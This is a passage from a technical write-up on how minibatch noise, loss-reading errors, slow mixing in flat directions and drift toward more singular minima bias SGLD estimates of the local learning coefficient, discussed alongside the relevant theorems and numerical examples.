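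Finding a good anchor normally takes extra computation, but an LLC chain already has one, w*, because it starts there and should stay nearby. The method needs one pass over the data to compute ∇L_n(w*), and after that it needs two gradients per data point instead of one.

In linear regression with one weight, Gaussian inputs and unit label noise, the remaining gradient variance is 2(w − w*)². At equilibrium with a million data points, this is about 2.8×10⁻⁵, compared with about 1 for the plain gradient. The noise term at ε = 10⁻⁶ falls from 2.6 to 0.00007, so the 1.8% step-size error becomes the larger of the two.

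At a singular minimum, the gain from the control variate can disappear. In the model w²x with w* = 0, the gradient of every data point is zero at the anchor, so the control variate subtracts nothing. This matters little, because the noise there was adding only 1.9%. In the valley example, with the anchor at w1 = 0, w2 = 1, the control variate changes the variance of the label noise across the valley from w2² to (w2 − 1)². This greatly reduces the noise near the anchor but increases it below w2 = ½, including at the crossing, where the plain gradient has no noise.

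How much label noise the control variate removes therefore depends on how far the chain moves. A weight that diffuses freely moves by about √(εk), which is between 0.03 and 0.07 in the deep linear network runs of Lau and colleagues. If the weights are of order 1, the control variate removes more than 99% of the label noise. In a layer of width 1,000, however, ordinary initialization gives weights of about 0.03. A freely diffusing weight moves by that much even in the shortest of these runs, so much less of the noise would cancel.

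### When minibatches save computation

Majka and colleagues dispute the earlier finding that the amount of computation SGLD needs does not depend on batch size. They count the gradient evaluations that independent chains need to estimate the mean of a Lipschitz function (one whose slope is bounded) to within a root mean square error of δ.

Discretization error and minibatch noise both limit the step size in the rescaled time. Controlling discretization error requires about 1/δ steps per unit of time, and controlling minibatch noise requires about (1/b − 1/n)/δ². SGLD needs the larger of these two step counts. The resulting amounts of computation are given below, without constants and logarithmic factors.

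| Dataset | Batch | Full gradients | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| n < 1/δ² | 1/b − 1/n ≥ δ | 1/δ³ | (n − b)/(n²δ⁴) |
| n < 1/δ² | 1/b − 1/n < δ | 1/δ³ | b/(nδ³) |
| n ≥ 1/δ² | 1/b − 1/n ≥ δ | n/δ | (n − b)/(nδ²) |
| n ≥ 1/δ² | 1/b − 1/n < δ | n/δ | b/δ |

Full gradients take less computation only if the dataset is small (n < 1/δ) and the batch is a small enough fraction of it (less than 1 − δn).

For a large dataset, the number of evaluations needed hardly changes with b until b reaches about 1/δ, then grows in proportion to b. With δ = 0.001 and 100,000 data points, estimating the mean of sin x took about 700,000 evaluations for b = 20, 680,000 for b = 50 and 730,000 for b = 100.

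Dataset size mattered far more in their experiments. For the same function, SGLD needed four to five times as much computation as full gradients at 100 data points, but only about 1/17,000 as much at 10 million. At 1,000 points, the predicted boundary, SGLD needed less computation for sin x, while full gradients needed less for sin x + |x| + 1.

For LLC estimation, δ must be small relative to the width of the posterior. With δ at a tenth of that width, roughly 0.1/√n, the formulas still give SGLD a 100-fold advantage at a million data points, while the exact calculation for the quadratic case gave a factor of at most about 14. They differ because the bounds shrink the full-gradient step in proportion to δ, which is unnecessary for a Gaussian target. The experiments impose the same restriction because their step-size search starts at 4δ and only halves the step from there.

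A more basic limitation is that Majka and colleagues assume strong dissipativity for the drift from every data point. For a gradient drift, this means that the loss on each data point is strongly convex with the same constant K. This excludes every degenerate minimum and even ordinary linear regression with two weights, because one data point leaves the loss flat in one direction. Their regimes can therefore guide the comparison between SGLD and full gradients in sharp, well-determined directions, but not in flat ones.

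### Tests without label noise

The case for using minibatches in LLC estimation rests on experiments because no theorem supports it. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, acknowledge that minibatch gradients remove the formal guarantee of unbiased posterior sampling, and instead rely on tests with deep linear networks and a comparison with MALA. Lau and colleagues report the same experiments.

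None of these tests used label noise, so the noise factor in the quadratic case is exactly 1. The only residuals come from the chain moving away from w*. In a one-layer network with 3,000 inputs and a million data points, these residuals have a variance of about 0.04, compared with 1 for unit label noise.

Noisy labels would have made the test much harder for the networks. The networks' inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, with a mean square of 33. In a one-layer network with these inputs and unit label noise, the step sizes used for a million data points would give noise factors between 2.7 and 9.7.

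The comparison with MALA has the same gap. It used a small ReLU network with b = 32, ε = 10⁻⁵ and between 100 and 100,000 data points, and the two samplers agreed at every dataset size. Lau and colleagues say that the set-up is unfavourable to SGLD, but the noiseless labels favour it. With unit label noise and 100,000 data points, the quadratic formula predicts that SGLD would overestimate the contribution of a direction with h = 1 by a factor of about 7, while at 100 data points the effect would be negligible. Repeating the comparison with noisy labels would take little compute and would test the part of the method that the published comparison leaves out.

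Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate as deep linear networks trained. For this, they replaced the labels at each checkpoint with that checkpoint's own outputs, so the residuals at w* were zero even before the network had learned the task. This made every checkpoint a global minimum, as they intended, and also removed the label noise.

Some practical uses resemble these tests. In most of Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 runs, the training loss reached zero, so the gradients of individual training images must have been small at w*. In a language model, however, the losses and gradients of individual examples stay large even at the best parameter because text is never fully predictable, so minibatch noise stays large too.

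### Errors in the loss readings

Even a perfect sample of parameters gives a wrong estimate if the recorded losses are inaccurate, because the estimator multiplies any error in them by nβ.

Lau and colleagues record the minibatch loss in place of L_n, which is one source of error. With unit Gaussian label noise ξ, the loss on one data point at the true parameter is ½ξ², which has a standard deviation of 0.71. For b = 500, one reading contributes an error of about 2,300 to the estimate of λ. Averaging 5,000 independent readings, the last tenth of a 50,000-step run, reduces the error to 32. An error of that size might be tolerable for λ = 10,000 but not for λ = 100.

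The published algorithm records the batch loss before it updates the parameters. Recording it afterwards would measure the loss just after a step taken to reduce it on that same batch. In the sharp direction of the quadratic example at ε = 10⁻⁶, this would lower the expected estimate from 1.84 to −3.4.

Cycling through fixed batches reduces the random error. A complete pass uses every data point once, so the part of the reading error that does not depend on w cancels exactly. Here a pass takes 2,000 steps, so 5,000 readings cover two and a half passes, which leaves an error of about 10 instead of 32. Averaging over a whole number of passes would remove the part that does not depend on w.

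But fixed batches also introduce a small bias. Lau and colleagues describe the recycled loss as an unbiased estimate of L_n(w_k), which is true only if the batch is independent of the chain's position. For a direction that relaxes well within one pass, the quadratic model gives the size of the error:

1. The gradient errors ξ of the fixed batches sum to zero over a pass, so the errors of two different batches have a covariance of about −s²/n.
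2. The position w_k contains −(ε/2)nβ times a decaying sum of recent errors, with weights that add up to about 2/(εA). The current batch is not among them.
3. The mean of ξ_k w_k is therefore about s²/(hn) when γ is negligible. The recorded loss is too high by this amount, because the chain has adapted to the batches it saw recently.
4. Multiplying by nβ gives an excess of βs²/h in the estimate.

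With a million data points and s² = h, each such direction contributes 0.072 too much, which is 14% of its correct value of 1/2. Neither a smaller step nor a larger batch reduces this excess, as long as the direction still relaxes within a pass. Without label noise, s² is zero at w*, so the deep linear network tests could not reveal this bias either.

Every estimate uses the baseline L_n(w*), so an error in it does not average out. The published algorithm computes it on the full dataset. Computing it on a single batch of 500 would shift the result by about 2,300 in a random direction, and longer chains would reduce the apparent uncertainty without correcting the shift. Even a baseline computed on 900,000 of the million data points would typically be off by 17.

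A much better way to save compute is to evaluate the loss at w_k and at w* on the same batch and record the difference, which cancels most of the label noise. In regression with unit noise, the error per reading falls to about √(2λnβ/b), which is 170 for λ = 100, and the average over 5,000 independent readings has an error of 2.4 instead of 32. The control variate already requires a forward pass at w* on every batch, so a chain that uses one can record these differences with almost no extra computation.

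## How slowly chains mix in flat directions

A smaller step size reduces the discretization error and the minibatch noise, but the chain covers less simulated time in the same number of steps. Whether that time is long enough depends on the relaxation time in each direction. The quadratic example showed that soft directions relax slowly. At a degenerate minimum, some directions have no curvature, so the quadratic formula does not apply, but a change of units gives their relaxation times.

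### The rescaling law

Take one parameter with loss L = w^(2k) and leave out the Gaussian term. (In this section k is the exponent, not the number of steps.) The Langevin diffusion is

dw = −k nβ w^(2k−1) dt + dB_t.

Now measure w in units of σ = (nβ)^(−1/(2k)) and time in units of σ², so that w = σu and t = σ²τ. All factors of nβ cancel:

du = −k u^(2k−1) dτ + dB_τ.

The relaxation time of u is therefore a constant c_k, and that of w is c_k(nβ)^(−1/k). The equilibrium width of w is of order σ. Near the minimum, the drift is so weak that w follows almost pure Brownian motion, which takes time of order σ² to spread over this width.

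A direction of this kind contributes 1/(2k) to λ, so flatter directions contribute less. They also take longer to settle. The table uses a million data points (nβ ≈ 72,400). The constants c_k, calculated numerically, are about 0.50, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19, and describe how fast the mean loss approaches equilibrium. The position of w takes two to four times longer than the mean loss to stop depending on its starting point.

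| k | Contribution to λ | Width σ | Relaxation time | Steps at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Steps at ε = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0037 | 0.0000069 | 7 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.00083 | 830 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.0047 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.020 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

If the loss is cw^(2k), then nβc replaces nβ. Reducing c by a factor of 10,000 makes a quadratic direction 10,000 times slower but a direction with k = 5 only 6.3 times slower. The soft quadratic direction from the earlier example, which needs about 121,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶, is slower than every direction in the table, so slow mixing alone is not a sign of degeneracy.

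More data shortens the relaxation time but increases the number of steps needed to reach it. Sharp directions require the step size ε to shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ), so the number of steps grows like (nβ)^(1−1/k). Going from 1 million to 100 million data points multiplies the number of steps by about 9 for k = 2 and 32 for k = 5.

*Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts* (2025) describes the same kind of growth in a model of N interacting particles, whose average follows a Langevin diffusion at inverse temperature N. As N grows, the log-Sobolev constant of the whole system stays bounded if the only critical point is non-degenerate, but grows like a power of N if the minimum is degenerate. The rescaling law gives √N for a quartic minimum.

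A run that is too short loses more of the flatter contributions than the relaxation times alone suggest. A chain that starts at the minimum spreads no faster than free Brownian motion, so after a time t the direction contributes at most

nβ × (2k−1)(2k−3)···1 × t^k.

This bound grows linearly with time for a quadratic direction but as t⁵ for k = 5. Lau and colleagues ran their deep linear networks for times between 0.001 and 0.005. With nβ ≈ 72,400, a direction with k = 5 would contribute at most 0.0002 after a time of 0.005, compared with 0.1 at equilibrium. A direction with k = 3 would contribute at most 0.0011 after a time of 0.001, compared with 0.167 at equilibrium. The average loss can therefore level off once the sharper directions have settled, long before the flattest ones contribute noticeably.

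### Exactly flat and nearly flat directions

In an exactly flat direction the loss is constant, so only the Gaussian term pulls the chain back. The position takes about 2/(εγ) steps to relax, which is 2 million steps for γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. A run that covers a time of 0.005 completes 0.25% of one relaxation time.

Slow mixing along a flat valley does not harm the estimate of λ, because an exactly flat direction adds nothing to λ. It is usually harmless even if the valley changes shape along its length, because a quadratic direction across the valley contributes 1/2 whatever its curvature. A chain that has explored only a short stretch can therefore still give the right answer for the stratum it is in. Slow mixing even helps to keep the measurement local.

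Unlike an exactly flat direction, a nearly flat one contributes to λ, but a short run misses that contribution. The loss along a nearly flat direction may be quadratic with tiny curvature, or it may rise like a high power of w. In a short run, the chain's variance along this direction grows like t, just as in an exactly flat direction, and the direction barely affects the recorded loss. The two kinds therefore look the same until the run is long enough for the nearly flat direction to start contributing.

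Raising γ makes flat directions relax faster but reduces the contribution of the nearly flat ones. With γ = 100, an exactly flat direction relaxes in 20,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 million. The Gaussian term then limits the standard deviation in every direction to 0.1. For nβ ≈ 72,400, a quadratic direction with curvature near 1 keeps almost its full contribution, while the contribution of a quartic direction falls from 0.25 to about 0.22 and that of a direction with k = 5 falls from 0.1 to less than 0.007. A γ that barely affects sharp directions can therefore remove the contribution of the directions that make a minimum degenerate.

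### When one coordinate sets the stiffness of another

In the loss w1²w2², each coordinate's relaxation time depends on the value of the other. If w2 stays fixed, the loss is quadratic in w1 with curvature 2w2². With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the spread of w1 takes about 7 steps to relax at w2 = 1, 690 steps at w2 = 0.1 and 65,000 steps at w2 = 0.01. At w2 = 0, only the Gaussian term acts on w1, and relaxation takes a million steps.

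Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a heuristic calculation for the general case w1^(2k_1)w2^(2k_2). Suppose the chain starts on the axis w2 = 0, away from the origin. Then w2 moves quickly and w1 slowly, so w2 settles as if w1 were constant. Its relaxation time is proportional to

(nβ)^(−1/k_2) |w1|^(−2k_1/k_2),

which grows without limit as w1 approaches zero. The mean of nβL after settling is 1/(2k_2), and this does not depend on w1. So the position of the slow coordinate determines how long the estimate takes to settle but not the value it settles to.

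The approximation fails near the crossing, where neither coordinate is faster than the other. Both coordinates there have a width of about (nβ)^(−1/4), or 0.061, and mix in a time of order (nβ)^(−1/2), or a few thousand steps at ε = 10⁻⁶.

Two chains on this loss can therefore need very different burn-in periods, even though λ = 1/2 at both starting points. After 1,000 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶, a chain that started at w1 = 0, w2 = 1 gives an estimate very close to the correct value of 0.5. For a chain that started at the crossing, the expected value is at most 0.073. If a network moves toward a crossing during training, estimates from runs of a fixed length could fall because of the longer burn-in alone.

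### Theorems for low temperature

Since nβ acts as an inverse temperature, a large dataset corresponds to a low temperature. Mathematicians have studied how the Poincaré and log-Sobolev constants behave in this limit. For the loss w^(2k), rescaling w shows that both constants are proportional to (nβ)^(−1/k), because they have the units of a squared length. The relaxation time of the position is twice the Poincaré constant.

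For more general losses, the main tool is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. It requires the gradient to be large wherever the excess loss is large:

L(w) − min L ≤ (C/2)|∇L(w)|².

The smallest C that works everywhere is the PL constant C_PL. If C_PL is finite, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges exponentially fast from every starting point.

Chewi and Stromme (2024) show in *The ballistic limit of the log-Sobolev constant equals the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant* that if the loss has a unique global minimizer and satisfies a mild growth condition, nβ times the log-Sobolev constant of the target distribution exp(−nβL) converges to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant C_PL as nβ grows. When C_PL is finite, nβ times the Poincaré constant converges to one over the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the minimizer. The Poincaré result is more relevant for a chain that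 starts at the minimum and stays there, because its limit depends only on the curvature at the minimum, while the log-Sobolev limit depends on the worst place in the whole landscape.

A degenerate isolated minimum violates the PL condition. For the loss w⁴, the ratio of the loss to the squared gradient is 1/(16w²), which is unbounded near zero. *Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts* states more generally that if a loss is strongly convex far from the origin and has a single critical point, the PL condition holds if and only if the Hessian at that point is non-singular.

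The quartic shows that failing the PL condition is less serious for a sampler than for an optimizer. Under gradient flow on w⁴, the loss falls only like 1/t². The Langevin diffusion still converges exponentially, because noise keeps it at distances of order (nβ)^(−1/4) from the minimum, where the gradient is not negligible. However, its relaxation time is of order (nβ)^(−1/2), longer than the 1/(nβ) for a quadratic minimum.

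When the minimizers are not isolated, the relationship between C_PL and the log-Sobolev constant no longer holds. Chewi and Stromme give the example of a loss proportional to the squared distance from a solid convex set. C_PL is finite, but the log-Sobolev constant does not shrink to zero because the distribution approaches the uniform distribution on the set. They ask whether C_PL determines how fast the log-Sobolev constant approaches its limit. Their proof does not extend to this question because it relies on strong convexity around a unique minimizer. They also describe concurrent bounds by other researchers, which grow in proportion to nβ when there are several minimizers.

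### Why the PL condition excludes crossings

The minima of a network's loss form curves and surfaces, which the PL condition allows as long as they are smooth. In *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, Rebjock and Boumal (2023) prove that if a twice continuously differentiable loss satisfies the PL condition near a minimum, the minima there form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive in every direction perpendicular to it. They also show that, near a minimum, the condition is essentially equivalent to quadratic growth, meaning that the excess loss is at least a constant times the squared distance to the nearest minimum.

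Quadratic growth makes it clear why two lines of minima cannot cross:

1. The loss is constant along each line, so at the crossing the Hessian is zero in both directions.
2. The directions in which a positive semidefinite Hessian is zero form a linear space. The Hessian is therefore also zero along the diagonal between the lines, and the loss rises more slowly than quadratically there.
3. A point on the diagonal at distance r from the crossing lies at a distance proportional to r from both lines, so quadratic growth would require a loss of at least order r². This contradicts the previous step.

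For w1²w2², the loss on the diagonal w1 = w2 = r is only r⁴. The local PL constant is 1/(2(w1² + w2²)), which is 1/2 at a distance of 1 from the crossing, 50 at a distance of 0.1 and infinite at the crossing itself. (The theorem needs two continuous derivatives. Rebjock and Boumal show a once-differentiable function that satisfies the PL condition although its minima form a cross.)

Matrix factorization is an example closer to networks. If two factors can represent products of rank up to r, and the loss is strongly convex in the product, then the set of minima is smooth when the best product has rank exactly r. The guarantee does not cover a best product of lower rank. In the two-weight network, the PL condition holds near every point of the hyperbola w1w2 = 1, but it fails where the lines of minima cross when the correct function is zero.

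This restriction seriously limits the theorems' relevance to LLC estimation. Where the PL condition holds, λ is half the number of positive Hessian eigenvalues and the multiplicity is 1, so λ can be found without a sampler. The theorems cover these minima but exclude the singular points for which Lau and colleagues designed the estimator.

### Mixing along a smooth surface

Gong, He and Shen (2025), in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures*, prove a Poincaré inequality for non-isolated minima. They require the minima to lie in a bounded region and the PL condition to hold only near them, allowing local maxima but no saddle points elsewhere. The local version matters because a global PL condition would rule out a circle of minima. Gradient flow would then shrink the whole parameter space continuously onto the minima, and a plane cannot shrink onto a circle in this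 way.

Under these conditions and some further regularity assumptions, the minima form a single smooth, closed surface. If the surface is more than a point, then for large enough nβ the Poincaré constant has an upper bound that does not depend on nβ. This bound is inversely proportional to the first non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which governs how fast Brownian motion spreads over the surface. The proof shows that the chain quickly reaches a thin shell around the surface, then treats the motion within the shell as nearly a product of motion along the surface and motion across it.

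The example loss |w|³/3 − |w|²/2 in the plane has a circle of minima with radius 1. With nβ ≈ 72,400 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the radial spread relaxes in about 14 steps, while the position around the circle takes about 2 million. This slow motion determines the Poincaré constant but does not contribute to λ. A guarantee based on that constant would therefore require millions of steps, even though the estimate of λ settles within a hundred.

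Many networks also fail the boundedness condition. The hyperbola w1w2 = 1 extends to infinity, and so does the set of minima of any ReLU network in which one layer can grow while the next shrinks. The Gaussian term confines the chain, but it also changes the loss being sampled, so the theorem does not apply directly.

No comparable general result exists for singular minima. *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2026) notes that extending the low-temperature arguments to them "doesn't seem straightforward", partly because the order of degeneracy may depend on the direction. It gives one exception, a method for convex degenerate losses, which include w⁴ but not w₁²w₂².

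### The lazy-training guarantee

Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, prove a convergence theorem for wide neural networks whose output is multiplied by a large factor, so that training needs only small changes in the weights. Their proof uses the tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different data points. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive, a small change in the weights can move the outputs in any direction, and training cannot get stuck.

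The expected excess loss provably falls exponentially until the weights leave a ball around their starting values. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive bound inside the ball, but the kernel may become degenerate outside it, so the guarantee ends there. With a large enough output factor, the weights stay inside the ball forever with high probability.

This result has little bearing on LLC estimation, because the process that Oberweis and Cayci call SGLD is a continuous-time model of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and its noise vanishes at a minimum. It converges to zero excess loss, whereas a posterior sampler should settle at a mean excess loss of λ/(nβ). By Rebjock and Boumal's argument for regression, a non-degenerate kernel also makes the set of perfect fits smooth, so this theorem excludes crossings as well.

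### Preconditioning

If no single step size suits all directions, the obvious remedy is to give each direction its own. Preconditioned SGLD multiplies the drift by a positive definite matrix G and the injected noise by its square root. With g for the estimate of ∇log π, one step is

w′ = w + (ε/2)[G(w)g + Γ(w)] + √ε G(w)^(1/2) η, where Γ_i = Σ_j ∂G_ij/∂w_j.

If G is constant, Γ is zero and the underlying diffusion still has π as its stationary distribution. For a quadratic direction with stiffness A_i, the spread relaxes in about 1/(εG_iA_i) steps, so choosing G_i = 1/A_i would make all relaxation times equal.

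Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, take G from the optimizer RMSprop, which keeps a running average v_i of the squared minibatch gradient for each weight. They set G_i = 1/(δ + √v_i), with δ = 10⁻⁵ by default, so weights with small recent gradients take larger steps. In a test on a two-dimensional normal distribution with variances 0.16 and 1, the method gave lower covariance errors and less correlated samples than plain SGLD, especially at large step sizes. Hitchcock and Hoogland found it the most effective of the samplers they compared.

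RMSprop only partly evens out relaxation times. When s² = h, the typical size of a minibatch gradient is proportional to √h, so G_i is proportional to 1/√h instead of 1/h. For the sharp and soft directions of the quadratic example, this reduces the ratio of relaxation times from about 8,800 to about 88.

RMSprop also rescales each weight separately, while a flat direction usually combines several weights. At the balanced minimum w1 = w2 = 1 of the two-weight network, both weights have gradients of the same size, so RMSprop scales them equally and does not speed up motion along the valley.

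If a single weight is exactly flat, its gradient is zero and G_i rises to 1/δ = 100,000. In a direction with h = s² = 1 and b = 500, G_i is only about 22. The flat weight therefore receives noise with about 4,500 times the variance and moves roughly 67 times as far, unless the Gaussian term stops it. The extra noise speeds up movement in a direction that contributes nothing to λ and makes the chain less local.

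Practical versions leave out the correction term Γ, which accounts for changes in G as the chain moves. Li and colleagues, who drop it to save computation, prove that if the first and second derivatives are bounded, this adds a term of order (1−α)²/α³ to the bound on the mean squared error, where α is the weight that the running average gives to the past. For the usual α = 0.99, the term is about 10⁻⁴ times an unspecified constant. Deep linear networks do not have bounded derivatives, so this result does not cover them.

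Omitting the correction term may matter more in slow directions. The running average covers about the last 100 steps, so in a direction that takes much longer to relax, G follows the chain's position. In the limit where it follows perfectly, a one-dimensional chain without the correction has a stationary density proportional to π/G instead of π. In the model y = w²x + ξ from the last section, the gradient noise is proportional to |w|, so G is proportional to 1/|w|. The chain then spends too much time away from the minimum and gives an estimate of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Freezing G before sampling avoids this bias because the correction term is then zero.

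## Drift along the set of minima toward more singular points

After a Langevin chain has settled across a valley of minima, it still moves along the valley. It drifts toward the parts where the posterior is wider across the valley, so its motion is not free Brownian motion, even though the loss is constant along the valley floor. Where the valley crosses another line of minima, this drift can carry the chain into a stratum with a smaller λ.

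### The slow coordinate in Larsson's example

The last section used half of Larsson's heuristic calculation for the loss w1^(2k_1)w2^(2k_2). Near the axis w2 = 0, w2 is fast and w1 is slow, and once w2 has settled, the mean of nβL is 1/(2k_2) wherever w1 stands. The other half of the calculation gives the motion of w1:

1. The derivative of L with respect to w1 is 2k_1L/w1, so the Langevin diffusion has dw1 = −k_1(nβL)/w1 dt + dB_t.
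2. While w1 moves a short distance, w2 runs through its whole range many times, so only the mean of nβL matters.
3. Putting in 1/(2k_2) for that mean gives dw1 ≈ −(k_1/(2k_2)) dt/w1 + dB_t.

This is a Bessel process of dimension δ = 1 − k_1/k_2. When δ is a positive whole number, a Bessel process is the distance of a δ-dimensional Brownian motion from its starting point. Its drift is (δ − 1)/(2w1), a formula that also makes sense for other values of δ. Here δ is always below 1, so the drift points toward the crossing at w1 = 0 and grows without limit as the chain approaches it.

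The drift arises because the valley widens as w1 approaches 0, so more of the posterior volume lies there. At a fixed w1, the width of the posterior in w2 is proportional to |w1|^(−k_1/k_2), and so is the posterior mass per unit length of the valley. The drift in step 3 is exactly half the derivative of the logarithm of that mass with respect to w1.

If k_1 is greater than k_2, δ is negative. The chain reaches the crossing, moves onto the other axis, and stays there. On the new axis k_1 and k_2 swap roles, so the dimension is 1 − k_2/k_1, which lies between 0 and 1. The chain then keeps returning to the crossing but passes through it. λ falls from 1/(2k_2) on the first axis to 1/(2k_1) on the second, so the chain has moved to a more singular stratum.

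If k_1 = k_2, δ is zero on both axes. The chain reaches the crossing and stops there. The coefficient λ is the same at the crossing as on the axes, but the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2.

Both descriptions hold in the limit of large nβ, but in the equal case the limit poorly approximates what happens in practice. For w1²w2² with a million data points, γ = 1 and w* at a distance of 1 from the crossing, only about 27% of the localized posterior lies within 0.1 of the crossing in both coordinates, so a real chain would keep leaving the crossing.

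### From two coordinates to a general loss

Larsson's theorem extends part of this picture to every non-negative analytic loss. It orders the strata by depth, where one stratum is deeper than another if its λ is smaller, or if their λ values are equal and its multiplicity m is larger.

The theorem is about Dirichlet forms. For the Langevin diffusion the form is

E(f,g) = ∫ ∇f·∇g exp(−nβL) dw,

where f and g are smooth functions of the parameters. When f = g, it measures how quickly f fluctuates along the diffusion at equilibrium. Together with the density exp(−nβL), the form determines the diffusion completely. It is more convenient here than a stochastic equation, because Bessel processes of dimension below 1 do not solve an ordinary one once they reach zero.

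For functions f and g that vanish near all deeper strata and have gradients tangent to the stratum, Larsson proves that (nβ)^λ (log nβ)^(1−m) E(f,g) converges to ∫ ∇f·∇g dμ, an integral over the stratum alone. The limit is again a Dirichlet form and corresponds to a continuous random motion on the stratum, which can leave only by exiting the region under study or reaching a deeper stratum.

The pull toward more singular points appears in the density of the measure μ. In coordinates that resolve the singularity, this density can grow like |y|^(−p) near a deeper stratum, where y is a coordinate that vanishes there. If the resolution does not stretch volume in that coordinate, p is the λ of the current stratum divided by the λ associated with y = 0. For w1⁴w2², this ratio is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, which agrees with the Bessel calculation.

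The theorem suggests that a chain descends through ever more singular strata until it reaches the deepest one that a continuous path through the minima can reach. Larsson does not prove this. He leaves several steps open:

- The forms converge for each fixed pair of functions, which is not enough to show that the chain itself converges to the limiting motion.
- Each stratum has its own limiting motion, and nobody has joined these into one process.
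- The method needs isotropic noise, meaning equal variance in all directions. Larsson singles out noise whose covariance equals the Hessian as an important case that it does not cover.
- The loss must be analytic, so ReLU networks would require a separate theory.

The theorem also holds the dataset fixed while nβ grows, which can remove the singularity. In the earlier model y = w1w2x + ξ with zero as the true function, the minima of the population loss form two crossing lines. The training loss is lowest where w1w2 equals a random number of size about 1/√n, so its minima form a hyperbola with no crossing. With a million data points this shift is about 0.001, while the tempered posterior gives w1w2 a standard deviation of 0.0037 at w1 = 1. At β = 1/log n, the posterior is therefore too wide to separate the hyperbola from the crossing lines, and the lines remain a useful approximation, though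 they would not be at a much higher nβ on the same data.

### When staying put gives the right answer

As the last section explained, a chain can report the right λ for its stratum before it has explored the valley. To see how long that lasts, take the loss w1⁴w2², which is the earlier example w1²w2⁴ with its coordinates exchanged, and start at w1 = r on the axis w2 = 0, where λ = 1/2. Bessel processes have known arrival times, and for δ = −1 the median time to reach the crossing is 0.42r². The table compares this with the relaxation time of w2, for a million data points, ε = 10⁻⁶ and full gradients. (The arrival times leave out the Gaussian term.)

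| Distance r from the crossing | Steps for the spread of w2 to relax | Median steps to reach the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 420,000 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 106,000 |
| 0.25 | 1,800 | 26,000 |

Between these two times the average loss is stable and gives 1/2. This interval shrinks quickly as r falls and disappears below about r = 0.16, because w2 no longer settles before w1 reaches the crossing. Without the pull, Brownian motion would take about five times as long to reach the crossing from these distances.

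In this example, w1 moves by at most about 0.07 over simulated times of 0.001 to 0.005, the range Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks. Runs this short would stay in the starting stratum unless they began close to the crossing. For a trained network, the distance from w* to the nearest deeper stratum is generally unknown, but it may be small in wide layers because their individual weights are small.

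### When a longer or looser chain reports another stratum

A chain that runs long enough reaches the axis w1 = 0, and its mean of nβL falls from 1/2 to 1/4. No loss barrier blocks its path, and the loss is constant along the valley floor. An experimenter who extended the run to improve convergence would see an apparently settled estimate fall by half. Without the Gaussian term, about 80% of chains that start at r = 1 reach the crossing within a million steps, but only about 1 in 6,000 do so within 50,000 steps.

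The lower value is the correct volume exponent for a larger region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) note in *Almost Bayesian* that the coefficient of a ball is the smallest local λ inside it, so enlarging the ball can never raise the coefficient. This is why the local theorem requires w* to be at least as degenerate as every other minimum in the neighbourhood.

A small enough ball around w* always meets this requirement. Larsson proves that λ is lower semicontinuous on the set of minima, so λ can drop suddenly at a special point, but minima close enough to w* never have a smaller λ than w* does. The estimator's Gaussian factor, however, has no boundary, so it does not exclude more singular points farther away.

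Larsson's theorem allows for a Gaussian factor that multiplies μ and adds a drift pulling the chain along its stratum toward the anchor. He places the anchor at the origin, as in weight decay, but the same argument works for an anchor at w*. Near the crossing, the Gaussian pull stays bounded but the pull toward the deeper stratum does not, so no finite γ removes the deeper stratum's advantage in the limit of large nβ.

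At a finite nβ, γ can still counter the drift toward the crossing. In the example with w* at w1 = r, w2 = 0, the two drifts are −1/w1 toward the crossing and (γ/2)(r − w1) toward w*. The drift toward w* is the stronger one somewhere between the crossing and w* only if γr² is above 8, which requires γ above 8 at r = 1 and above 128 at r = 0.25.

The effect on the estimate follows from integrating out w2, which leaves a density in w1 proportional to

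(2nβw1⁴ + γ)^(−1/2) exp(−γ(w1 − 1)²/2)

for r = 1. With a million data points, numerical integration gives these values of λ_π, the estimate under exact sampling:

| γ | λ_π, with λ = 1/2 at w* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

At γ = 1, the value in most of Lau and colleagues' experiments, about 96% of the localized posterior has |w1| below 0.5. A perfect sampler would therefore give almost exactly the coefficient of the deeper stratum. A run of 50,000 steps would give 1/2, the correct value for w*, because it would not have reached equilibrium. In this example, incomplete mixing cancels the estimator's bias, so a sampler that mixed better would give a less accurate estimate.

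Raising γ to 100 prevents this drift but also suppresses the contribution of nearly flat directions, which causes the problem described in the last section. More data does not help, because the share of posterior mass in the neighbourhoods with the smallest local λ grows with n, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes.

### Minibatch noise on a smooth valley

The blog post *My impression of singular learning theory* expresses doubt that the theory applies to real networks, because its author sees no mechanism that would attract stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to singular points. Larsson's drift could be such a mechanism when the noise is isotropic. SGD has only minibatch noise, which varies with direction and position, while SGLD has both minibatch and isotropic noise.

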